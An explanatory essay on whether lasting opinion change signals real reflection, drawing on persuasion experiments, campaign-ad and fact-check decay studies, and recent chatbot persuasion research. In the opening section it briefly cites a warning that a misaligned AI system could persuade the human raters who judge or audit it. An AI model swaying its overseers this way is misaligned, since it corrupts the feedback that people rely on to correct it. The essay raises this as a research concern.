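# Persistence and decay of opinion change as a marker of genuine reflection

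## What persistence, decay and reflection mean

Opinion change is a difference between what a person thinks about a question at one time and what they think about it later. Psychologists and political scientists study how arguments, campaigns and conversations cause it and, less often, how long it lasts. Whether a change lasts can be a misleading sign of whether the person reflected, though it is natural to treat it as one. For example, a woman who opposes a charge on driving into her city might discuss it with a chatbot for ten minutes and come away mildly in favour. Two months later, a researcher asks her the same question again. If she is still in favour, the conversation may have made her think, or she may have kept the new view because she had already told her friends about it. If she opposes the charge again, the chatbot may have swayed her only briefly, or she may have changed her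 mind because she went on thinking about it.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with the language model GPT-4 Turbo (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). They reported that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper, and that the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset but say a reanalysis upholds the findings. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, found that nearly all experiments in this field measured opinion only right after the exchange.

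Persuasion researchers want a marker of reflection because a survey that ends minutes after a message cannot show whether people changed their minds or only their answers. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, distinguishes real change in underlying attitudes from a temporary rise in the probability of choosing one response over another. Designers of public deliberation, who bring citizens together to discuss a policy, have a similar doubt about the opinions that participants hold at the end. GovLoop's *Public Opinion, Public Judgment, and Public Wisdom* summarises Yankelovich and Friedman's view that information alone does not produce considered judgment, and that people have to work through the consequences of what they favour. Developers of AI systems also face this problem, because they train models on human judgments of which answers are better,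 and a model may be able to persuade the judges. If a rater changes her verdict after talking to the model, the developer would like to know whether she reconsidered or gave in. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that a system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it.

### Measuring what remains

The woman's answers alone show little about the conversation's effect, because opinions also change with the news, mood and much else. A researcher therefore randomly assigns people to a treated group, which has the conversation, or a control group, which does not. The *immediate effect* is the difference between the two groups right after the message, discussion or conversation. The *persistence ratio* is the treatment effect at a later follow-up divided by the immediate effect. *Decay* is the shrinking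 of the treatment effect between those two measurements.

Suppose that the groups give these average levels of support, on a scale from 0 to 100 (the figures are invented):

| Group | Before | Right after | At 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 50 | 62 | 57 |
| Control | 50 | 51 | 52 |

Both groups start at 50, so the effect at each later date is the gap between the rows. It is 62 − 51 = 11 points at first and 57 − 52 = 5 points after thirty days, which gives a persistence ratio of 5/11, or about 0.45. The treated group alone would show a gain of 12 points, of which 7 remained, for a ratio of 7/12, or about 0.58. But the control group rose by 2 points over the month without any conversation, and the treated group presumably would have too. Crediting that drift to the conversation makes the change look more durable than it was.

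A ratio of 0.45 after a month is close to what experimenters have found. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which defines the effect in the same way, British adults talked about politics with language models for nine minutes on average. In the study with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

Every ratio belongs to a particular interval, however, and 0.45 after a month is a much weaker result than 0.45 after a year. To compare studies with different follow-up dates, one has to assume some shape for the decay. The simplest is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of itself in every equal stretch of time:

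E(t) = E(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Here E(t) is the effect after t days and h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to halve. With E(0) = 11 and E(30) = 5, the half-life is 30 × ln 2 / ln(11/5), or about 26 days. The formula then predicts an effect of 2.3 points at sixty days and 1 point at ninety.

A single follow-up cannot test that prediction. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the starting height and the half-life, so it can fit any two falling points exactly. The table would be the same if the effect had dropped to 5 points in the first week and stayed there permanently, or if it had held at 11 for three weeks and then fallen sharply.

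In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) told American adults where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on policy issues, and found that about half of the cues' influence remained three days later. An earlier experiment by Coppock, which they discuss, used a different party cue and found no remaining influence after ten days. Both results may lie on one decay curve, or the two cues may have differed in strength. We can't tell which, because each experiment had only one follow-up.

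### Small effects and mixed averages

When the initial effect is small, small measurement errors can greatly change the ratio of the later effect to the initial one. If the true effects are 2 points at first and 1 point later, and each measurement is off by one point, an ordinary error in a survey, the researcher may observe 1 followed by 2 and report that the effect doubled, or observe 3 followed by 0 and report that it disappeared. In the earlier example, the same errors would only move the ratio between 0.33 and 0.60.

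Published ratios are often less certain than they look. Tappin and Hewitt estimated a ratio of 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.84, even though 773 people completed both surveys. In an experiment by Druckman and Nelson (2003), one of the examples in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, stressing the role of special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41, but only about half of the sample had come back. The later figure was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71, so the data are consistent with both complete decay and no decay.

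Ratios above 1 need the same caution. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) uses an index of how far people moved in the direction that a chatbot argued for. With a persuasive chatbot, the index was 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later; with a neutral chatbot, it was −0.020 and then 0.030. Subtracting the neutral figures gives effects of 0.107 and 0.128, a ratio of 1.2, whereas the persuasive chatbot's figures alone would give 1.8. But the comparison involves only about fifty people, and the reported test statistic implies that the later effect could lie anywhere from just above zero to about 0.25, which is consistent with either almost total decay or a doubling of the initial effect.

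Even a precise ratio can mislead, so every ratio should be reported with the later effect in points. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a panel study of 2,588 people who read either one or three messages about climate change. Repetition raised durability after one week from 32% to 83%, but three messages produced no more persuasion in absolute terms than one did, so the percentages alone would make repetition look far more powerful than it was.

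Averages can also conceal what happened to individuals. If a hundred treated people moved by 11 points on average and kept 5, each of them may have moved by 11 and kept 5, so that everyone's change partly faded. Or 78 may never have moved while 22 moved by 50 points each, with ten of those 22 keeping the whole change for at least a month and twelve going all the way back. Both cases give the same averages and the same ratio of 0.45. Asking the same people again only partly distinguishes the two cases, since nobody observes what a treated person would have thought without the conversation. The distinction matters a good deal here because reflection is something individuals do, and the persistence ratio describes a group.

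### Lasting, withstanding attack and surviving thought

A *reflective change* is a change of opinion that comes from the person's own weighing of relevant reasons, in a way that leaves them able to revise it. A man who agrees with the last speaker because he likes her voice has not weighed any reasons. A recruit to a sect may weigh real arguments, but if he also learns to treat every doubt as a betrayal, he can no longer revise his conclusions. The definition does not require the new opinion to be true, since people can reason carefully from false premises without noticing that they are false. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The definition also does not mention time, so whether reflective changes last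 is an empirical question.

*Persistence* means only that the person gives the same answer later. *Resistance* is the degree to which a changed opinion survives a direct counterargument. An opinion can persist without being resistant. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested health beliefs that American students took for granted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. The students had presumably held these beliefs for years. Their average agreement was 12.44 on a 15-point scale, and one hostile message of about 600 words lowered it to 9.94. McGuire argued that people avoid hearing such beliefs questioned and so never learn to defend them, just as someone who grows up in a germ-free room acquires no immunity.

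He also tried to give some students immunity by having them read a refutation of two counterarguments before the attack. When the attack used those same counterarguments, agreement held at 12.16. When it used new ones, agreement fell to 9.96, which was no better than with no preparation. Resistance is specific to particular objections, so a person may be able to answer one but not another.

An opinion has *stability under further reflection* if the person would keep it after more information, better arguments and more thought. This property resembles philosophers' accounts of idealized preferences, and it is hard to observe because it is hypothetical. A dogmatist who walks out whenever someone disagrees has highly persistent and resistant opinions, but his walking out is no evidence that they would survive if he stayed and listened.

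### Three claims about lasting change

People who treat the persistence of an opinion change as a marker of reflection may mean any of three things, and different evidence counts against each. Testing any of them requires some sign of reflection other than persistence.

The *necessity claim* is that reflective change lasts, so a change that fades was not reflective. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) considers an inference of this kind. Conversation with an AI tutor at first corrected students' misconceptions better than a textbook did, but much of that advantage had disappeared two months later. One explanation is that the tutor's explanations were fluent and easy to accept, and so prompted no deeper analysis. The paper also offers a simpler explanation, that the effect of any single lesson wears off. This is enough to cast doubt on the necessity claim, since a student may have thought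 through a proof last spring and be unable to reproduce it now. The definition of reflective change also creates a difficulty, because a person who remains able to revise an opinion will sometimes do so, and a follow-up survey will count that revision as decay.

The *sufficiency claim* is that if a change of opinion lasts, it came from reflection. Erber, Hodges and Wilson quote Gordon Allport's 1935 observation that attitudes fixed in childhood often persist through life, and they add that prejudiced and racist opinions are notorious for resisting change. Few people would say such attitudes came from weighing reasons. Tappin and Hewitt's experiment gives a milder case. They did not ask some respondents for their opinions in the first survey, and found that persistence was no weaker among them. This largely ruled out the possibility that people had merely remembered and repeated an earlier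 answer. Such persistence suggests that the respondents learned something, but it may have been only which side their party's leader was on.

The *evidential claim* is that a change is more likely to have been reflective if it lasts. Researchers often rely on this claim. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after fourteen days and describes this as consistent with cognitive processes beyond transient activation. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects that last for months are hard to attribute to inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers.

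Persistence is evidence of reflection exactly when reflective changes last more often than other changes, and its usefulness depends on how much more often. Suppose that half of all changes are reflective. If 60% of the reflective changes last and 40% of the others do, then 60% of lasting changes are reflective, which is modestly more than half. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the figure is 52%, and the researcher has learned almost nothing from the follow-up. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what causes the other changes. If the likely alternatives are inattention and politeness, whose effects fade quickly, persistence is good evidence of reflection. But the effects of childhood training and group loyalty don't fade quickly, and where these are the likely alternatives, a lasting opinion could even make reflection less probable.

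## The argument that lasting change is a sign of careful thought

The usual argument that reflective changes last more often than other changes runs as follows:

1. When a person thinks carefully about a question, she connects her opinion to reasons and to other things she believes.
2. People keep opinions that they have connected in this way.
3. People lose opinions that rest only on a mood, on who was speaking, or on how often they heard a slogan.
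4. So if a change of opinion lasts, careful thought probably produced it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that opinions shaped by moods, speakers and slogans fade sooner than considered ones. If both kinds lasted equally well, people might still keep the opinions they had thought through, but a lasting opinion would be no evidence of how the person had arrived at it.

### Plato's runaway statues

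The oldest form of the argument is in Plato's dialogue *Meno* (97d–98a). Socrates has pointed out that a man who has never been to Larisa, but believes correctly which road leads there, will guide travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why, in that case, people value knowledge above true opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which, as The Open University explains, were said to be so lifelike that they could move by themselves. True opinions are worth having while they stay, but like a statue left loose, they escape from the mind unless someone ties them down with "an account of the reason why" (as translated in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*). Once tied down, they become knowledge and remain in place.

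Meno has just given an example of a loose opinion. Socrates asked him whether the sophists, who claimed to teach virtue, really taught it, and Meno replied that sometimes he thought so and sometimes he didn't.

Plato's claim is narrower than the modern argument. He is speaking of true opinions, which are tied down by an account of why they are true. A man who works out an elaborate but mistaken route to Larisa has thought hard without gaining any knowledge. Socrates also says only that tied opinions stay, which leaves open that habit or a teacher's authority might hold an untied one in place equally well. He admits that he is conjecturing, and claims to know only that knowledge and right opinion are different.

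### The elaboration likelihood model

The modern version of this argument comes from the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, who wanted to explain why some persuasion lasts and some fades. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), they use *elaboration* to mean how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to an issue. Their model follows a message through a series of conditions, and one of their examples, a tax reform proposal from the Secretary of the Treasury, can illustrate them.

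A viewer must be motivated to think about the proposal, perhaps because it would change her own tax bill. She must also be able to think about it, and she can't if the details are too technical or her children are shouting. If both conditions are met, she compares the arguments with what she already knows and forms mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable thoughts about them. If she then stores these thoughts in memory, her attitude changes by what Petty and Cacioppo call the *central route*. They predict that the new attitude will be relatively enduring, resistant to counterarguments and a good guide to her behaviour.

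If any of these conditions fails, she may still change her mind because of a *peripheral cue*, anything that can persuade her without her examining the arguments. For example, the Secretary may look trustworthy or simply list many points. Petty and Cacioppo expect a change by this *peripheral route* to be temporary. Without any cue, she keeps her old attitude or returns to it. They regard the two routes as the ends of a continuum, where cues matter more the less she examines the arguments.

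They give several reasons why the central route should produce more lasting change. To evaluate each argument, the viewer has to recall what she already believes about taxes, which strengthens the connections among those beliefs. A viewer who only asks whether the Secretary is credible may never think about taxes. When a researcher telephones weeks later, the first viewer can recall her reasons and reach the same opinion again, or the opinion itself may come to mind more easily. She may also hold it more confidently because she remembers thinking about it.

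Some of these mechanisms could work without much thought. *Attitudes Over Time* (2021) describes the psychologist Russell Fazio's account, in which memory stores an attitude as a link between an object and an evaluation, such as "flower" and "pleasant". The stronger the link, the more easily the evaluation comes to mind, and the account doesn't require the person to have reasons for it. Petty and Cacioppo themselves accept that a peripheral attitude may persist if people encounter the message and the cue often enough. Their prediction applies to people who have received the same message and changed by the same amount.

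Confidence is also an imperfect guide to how much someone has thought. A person might hold on to an opinion because she feels she thought hard about it, even if she didn't. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, therefore distinguishes objective measures of elaboration, which capture how much people actually thought, from subjective ones.

### Experiments on persistence

Petty and Cacioppo developed the model from a review of existing studies of persistence, so those studies cannot independently test it. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) provides a better test. It draws a similar distinction between examining a message's arguments and relying on simple rules such as "people generally agree with people they like".

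Chaiken told students at the University of Massachusetts that they would later discuss a topic in a group. They then read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss the topic of the interview, which gave them a reason to think about it, while others expected to discuss a different topic. The administrator also either praised undergraduates or insulted them, and gave either two arguments or six. About ten days later, a caller who did not know which version each student had read telephoned them, supposedly for a campus opinion survey. Chaiken analysed the answers of 183 students.

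Right after reading, students who expected to discuss the topic were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference to them. The other students were more persuaded by the likable administrator, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. The table gives the effects in points on a 15-point scale, relative to a control group of students who had read about the other topic. The persistence ratios are calculated from her averages.

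| Topic the student expected to discuss | Administrator | Immediate effect | Effect about 10 days later | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the message | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 | 1.12 |
| Same as the message | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| Different | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| Different | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The likable administrator provides the clearest comparison because he initially changed both groups' opinions by almost the same amount. The students with a reason to think kept the whole change, while the others lost over a third of it. With the unlikable administrator, however, the persistence ratios were almost identical. Chaiken points out that the students with no reason to think had barely changed their opinions, so they had little change to lose. Her evidence that thinking preserves an opinion therefore comes mainly from one group's decline.

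It is also unclear when the thinking took place. Students who expected to discuss the topic spent longer reading and recalled slightly more arguments (2.40 against 1.98), but they did not list more thoughts in total. They were presumably still expecting the discussion when they got the follow-up call ten days later, since Chaiken had told everyone that the second session would be later in the semester. They may have kept their opinions because they went on thinking about the topic in the meantime, not because they had read the interview more carefully.

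Haugtvedt and Petty compared people high and low in *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, in *Personality and Persuasion* (1992). In their first experiment, a television advertisement persuaded both groups about equally, but two days later those who enjoyed thinking had kept more of the change. In the second, people high in the trait gave up a new opinion less readily when they met an opposing message. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* reports a field experiment in which need for cognition was also related to persistence.

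Haugtvedt and Petty's study is stronger because its groups started with equal immediate effects, but it could not randomly assign how much people enjoy thinking. People who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or more education, either of which might help a new opinion last. Experiments that prompt people to think avoid this problem. Petty, Haugtvedt and Smith reviewed the field in 1995 and concluded that attitudes formed with more elaboration tend to last longer and predict behaviour better. Their review included studies in which prompting people to think carefully before an attack on their opinion made them more resistant to it. These findings give fair support to the idea that thinking helps an opinion last, at least over days.

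### More thinking is not always better thinking

Elaboration measures how much people think, and people can think a great deal without being fair or accurate. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which people try to find out what is true, from biased elaboration, in which something pushes them towards favourable or unfavourable thoughts. A couple choosing a mortgage mostly want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents have a strong interest in one answer. They might spend evenings thinking of innocent explanations and connect their conclusion to years of memories.

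Both kinds of thinking belong to the central route, so the model gives no reason to expect the parents' opinion to fade sooner than the couple's. The same applies to thinking that relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel after acting against their own opinions. If biased thinking makes opinions last, persistence can show whether a person thought a lot or a little, but not whether they considered opposing reasons fairly.

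The model's definition of an argument is also unusually broad. It includes any information that helps a person judge what she considers central to the matter. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement showing a couple riding through majestic mountains. They say the scenery may be relevant information for teenage smokers who care about looking tough or independent, and may change their attitudes lastingly. They take the same view of an experiment by Snyder and DeBono, in which people concerned with their image offered to pay more for a coffee when its advertisement promised a cosy evening than when it described the flavour. On this definition, central processing shows that a message addressed something the person cared about, but the message may still have been far from a good reason to change her mind.

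Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion has one route rather than two, and that facts about the speaker and arguments about the issue both serve as evidence for a conclusion. A patient who checks her surgeon's record before accepting his advice has thought carefully, although mostly about the surgeon. Her opinion need not fade just because it rests on what she learned about him.

Thinking may also come after a change of opinion. Petty and Cacioppo note that repeated advertising can be enough to get people to buy a product or vote for a candidate, and that they may then become more motivated to think about their choice. Their attitudes could eventually become persistent and resistant to change. A researcher who found a voter still in favour of a candidate a year later might rightly conclude that the voter had thought about the candidate, but wrongly suppose that this thinking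 had led to the support.

### Reading persistence backwards

Despite these difficulties, researchers often use the model to infer how carefully people thought from how long an effect lasts. Two recent studies of AI dialogue make this inference in opposite directions.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 Americans on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Half of them spent about twelve minutes with the language model GPT-4.1 explaining the idea, applying it to given situations, and then creating and justifying examples of their own. The others talked to it about healthcare, pets or firefighters. On a seven-point questionnaire, the humility conversation raised scores by 0.19 points more than the control conversation, and the estimated effect was about the same fourteen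 days later (a persistence ratio of 1.02). The paper interprets this persistence as a sign of deeper processing. But the 95% interval for the change over those fourteen days runs from a loss to a gain of about 0.09 points, so about half of the effect could have disappeared.

A simpler explanation is that people could have learned only which answer was admirable and given it again two weeks later. The chatbot taught them to be willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, and the questionnaire then asked whether they reconsider their opinions when presented with new evidence. The paper cites evidence that wanting to look good does not unduly affect scores on such questionnaires, though people may answer differently after a lesson in humility. The task itself is the better reason to suspect reflection, since it is hard to create and justify one's own examples without thinking.

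*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) considers the opposite inference, from a fading advantage to shallow processing. Each of its 375 participants strongly believed some myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. They either discussed the myth with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage about it, or talked to the model about something unrelated. These were the average levels of belief, from 0 to 100, among those who completed every survey:

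| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The suggestion that the tutor was merely fluent depends on its advantage over the textbook having shrunk after two months, but the averages hardly show this. The tutor group was ahead by 9.9 points right after the lesson and by 9.4 points two months later. Adjusting for people's initial beliefs makes the decline somewhat larger, from 9.8 to 8.1. The later difference was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it had disappeared. Measured against the unrelated chat, the tutor's effect fell from 33.1 points to 18.3, a persistence ratio of 0.55, while the textbook's fell from 23.2 to 8.9, a ratio of 0.38. If persistence were a sign of deeper thought, the tutor would seem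 to have caused more of it than the textbook.

About two thirds of the decay in the tutor's effect came from falling belief among people whom nobody had tried to correct, rather than from tutored people returning to the myth. After the lesson, belief rose by 4.8 points in the tutor group and fell by 10 points in the unrelated-chat group.

The tutor group did feel more confident than the textbook group that they could explain the topic (76 against 63 out of 100), as one would expect if fluency had given them a sense of understanding. The paper also cites a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, but as evidence for ordinary decay, because conversations about conspiracy theories had no effect when the AI gave no evidence or rational arguments. But the tutor study did not directly measure fluency or depth of thought, and the humility study did not measure depth either. Without a measure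 of depth, researchers can attribute any lasting effect to deep thought and any fading effect to shallow thought, so no result would count against the theory.

### How much a lasting change should count

The evidential claim can be stated exactly with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that a reflective change lasts divided by the chance that any other change lasts. To update a belief about whether a change was reflective, one multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

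posterior odds = prior odds × P(lasts | reflective) / P(lasts | not reflective)

Suppose a researcher thinks, before any follow-up, that a given change has a 0.3 probability of being reflective. Suppose also that reflective changes have a 0.5 chance of lasting two months and other changes have a 0.25 chance. If the change lasts two months, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the odds that it was reflective from about 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to about 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The change is still more likely than not to have come about in some other way. If both kinds of change had the same chance of lasting, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 0.3.

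Fading is weaker evidence in this example. Half of the reflective changes and three quarters of the others fade, so the ratio for a faded change is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The probability of reflection falls only from 0.3 to 0.22.

Biased thinking makes persistence considerably weaker evidence of reflection. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 changes are reflective and 150 of those last. Of the other 700, half come from biased but effortful thinking and last as often as the reflective ones, while the rest are shallow and last a quarter of the time. About 262 of the 700 will then last, and the probability that a lasting change was reflective is 150 out of 412, or 0.36. If heavy repetition made 60% of all the unreflective changes last, the probability would fall to 0.26. That is below the 0.30 probability for any change, so persistence would count slightly against reflection.

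Chaiken's persistence ratios cannot be used as the probabilities in this calculation, because they compare average effects rather than count how many individual changes lasted. Her experiment, like Haugtvedt and Petty's, compares people who had more reason or inclination to think with people who had less. To find the likelihood ratio for reflection, researchers would instead have to compare people who thought equally hard but differed in how fairly they treated the evidence.

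## How fast the effects of campaigns, fact-checks and canvassing fade

Whether a persistence ratio of 0.5 after a month is high depends on how long ordinary persuasion lasts. Studies of television advertisements, newspaper opinion pieces, doorstep conversations and fact-checks provide a baseline, though none of them involved an AI system. Some of the effects they measured disappeared completely within days, while others lasted for months.

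### Television advertising

In January 2006, when Texas Governor Rick Perry was running for re-election, researchers randomly chose when his television advertisements would start in 18 of the state's media markets and how much airtime they would get. The main advertisement showed landscapes and everyday Texans while Perry talked about his pride in the state. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters every day for the study, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a centre that promotes randomised trials, the advertisements raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they ran, and their effect on the following week's opinion was −0.17 points. The persistence ratio is −0.04, or effectively zero.

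*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) combined interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign with records of the advertisements shown in their areas. It estimated that an advertisement lost half its effect in about four days, but that 5% to 10% remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one to two days, and the study found no lasting effect. The advertisements were not randomised, so other campaign activity might explain part of the pattern. But the presidential advertisements had no effect on people who never watched television news, which suggests that the estimates reflect the advertising itself.

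The estimated half-lives of these effects depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. For the presidential campaign, an exponential curve gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which drops steeply and then levels off, gave 2 days. The curves gave similar estimates of the small effect left after six weeks, and those with a steep drop and a long tail fitted the data slightly better.

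These brief changes still affected votes. In the county results from 2000, an advertisement shown on the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one shown during the previous six weeks. A voter may act on an opinion that she would have dropped a week later, so a change that fades can affect behavior as well as survey answers.

Both teams suspect that most viewers did little thinking. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the fading fits *priming*, in which a message temporarily brings considerations to mind, better than *on-line processing*, in which people update an overall judgment as each message arrives and store the result. Neither team measured how much viewers thought, so they too inferred it from how long the effects lasted. On-line processing also differs from reflection because the stored judgment can remain after the person has forgotten the messages behind it, and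 a voter who no longer remembers why she supports a candidate will find it hard to reconsider her reasons.

People can also remember a message without changing their opinion. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) reports an experiment that assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. Three of the ads barely moved opinion and the effect of a fourth faded within a day, although voters remembered a fact from one of the ads.

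### Newspaper opinion pieces

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found much slower decay. They recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Most were given one of five published articles arguing for libertarian positions, while a control group read nothing. The articles took two to four minutes to read and moved opinion on their own topics by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and about half still remained after thirty, though Coppock and colleagues had expected it to keep shrinking.

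Simple exponential decay can't produce this result. An effect that halves in ten days should halve twice more by day thirty, leaving only 12.5%. Coppock and colleagues suggest instead that the immediate effect has two parts, with priming fading quickly and information staying. If each part accounts for half, the share left after t days is

E(t)/E(0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−t/h)

where h is now the half-life of the priming part alone. With a half-life of two days, for example, the formula gives 52% after ten days and 50% after thirty. A study with a single follow-up at ten days would have missed this levelling off.

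The same team ran a second experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, and again about half of the effect remained after ten days. They take the persistence as a sign that underlying attitudes changed. That is plausible, but each article argued only one side. One moved readers towards seeing climate change as less of a problem, and a reader might keep that view for a month because she had not come across a reply.

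### Conversations at the door

*Deep canvassing* is doorstep campaigning in which volunteers ask voters about their own experiences and listen without judging them. The best-known early study of it, by LaCour and Green, tested conversations about same-sex marriage, and *Science* retracted it in 2015. Kalla and Broockman, who helped expose the study's problems, point out in Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction left the hypothesis unproven rather than disproved.

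*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports an experiment in Miami with 501 voters who answered the door to a canvasser. Some talked for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and the canvasser asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The rest talked about recycling. In every survey from three days to three months later, the voters who had talked about prejudice were more accepting of transgender people.

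We can't calculate a persistence ratio from this experiment, because nobody surveyed the voters right after the conversation. A short-lived component like the one in the opinion-piece study could already have faded by the third day. Question wording also affected the results. The conversation seemed to have no effect on support for a law against discrimination until the six-week survey, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. The effect was then 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.30 at three months. A researcher who compared only the first and last surveys might have thought the effect had grown.

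The change also persisted when, during the six-week survey, the researchers showed both groups an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the difference between them stayed at 0.40 points. By three months, the advertisement's effect had disappeared.

Three larger experiments, with 6,869 voters in all, help to show what made such conversations work (Kalla and Broockman, 2019, *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*). In one experiment, about unauthorised immigrants, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations that also included an exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the median to about the 53rd percentile.

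Kalla and Broockman offer two explanations for the power of stories, with opposite implications for reflection. One is that people absorbed in a story are less critical and argue back less. If so, some of the most durable effects in this literature came partly from reduced scrutiny. The other is that voters who don't feel judged can admit the merits of an opposing view and begin to treat its arguments as their own, which is much closer to reflection. The experiments do not isolate either mechanism. Conversations in which the canvasser only shared other people's stories on video also reduced prejudice, so voters need not recall a similar experience of their own. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later tested different uses of stories separately and found support for *perspective-getting*, in which people hear about someone else's experiences.

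### Fact-checks and a coding error

Fact-checks are a better test of the necessity claim because they give people accurate information about a specific question. During the 2020 US election season, Coppock and several co-authors ran eight panel experiments on political misinformation and corrections to it, with 17,629 participants. Their article reported that 66% of the fact-checks' effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, published on Coppock's website, replaces both figures:

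| Time after the fact-check | Main text of the article | Appendix of the article | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 66% | 49% | 48.9% |
| More than two weeks | 50% | 43% | 34.3%, not distinguishable from zero |

The figures in the main text came from an earlier version of the analysis, and nobody had recalculated them. The 43% in the appendix was wrong because someone had copied the code for the one-week analysis and only partly edited it for the later survey. The code therefore calculated the later persistence ratio from people's answers after one week.

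This mattered because the 43% was the article's only statistical evidence that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. With the right answers, the ratio is 0.34 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.76). The effect is 4.4 points in the intended direction, with an interval from 11.6 points in that direction to 2.8 points in the opposite one.

This kind of mistake is hard to notice in a persistence ratio because almost any number between 0 and 1 looks reasonable. A ratio of 43% after two weeks seemed plausible after 49% at one week. The mistake was easier to see in the effects measured in points. One of the article's graphs showed the effect at exactly the same height on two dates, because the code had produced the same estimate twice.

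Even the corrected figures don't form a decay curve, because the one-week ratio pools 24 experiments while the later one covers only the six issues that the researchers followed for longer. Some of the drop from 49% to 34% may reflect the choice of issues. Results also varied widely across the six issues. Five fact-checks had a detectable effect at first, and only one still did after two weeks. It concerned a claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children, and its effect had barely decayed. For two of the others, the later estimate pointed in the wrong direction. The conclusion in the errata that one correction survived and the rest did not is a little too strong for such imprecise estimates.

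Chae, Groeling and Song also found similar fading in two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, summarised in *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026). Most of a fact-check's effect disappeared within two weeks, but reminders to think about accuracy, or prompts that led people back to the facts, made it last longer. The summary suggests that people may still remember the correction but stop thinking of it. However, a prompt that leads people back to the facts may also persuade them again.

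### Good reasons that fade

These are the main results for which a comparison over time is possible:

| Form of persuasion | People | Delay | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements, Texas 2006 | About 1,000 interviews a day | 1 week | None |
| Television advertisements, US presidential election 2000 | About 12,000 | 6 weeks | 5–10% |
| Opinion pieces, online workers | 3,571 | 10 and 30 days | About 50% both times |
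| Opinion pieces, professionals | 2,181 | 10 days | About 50% |
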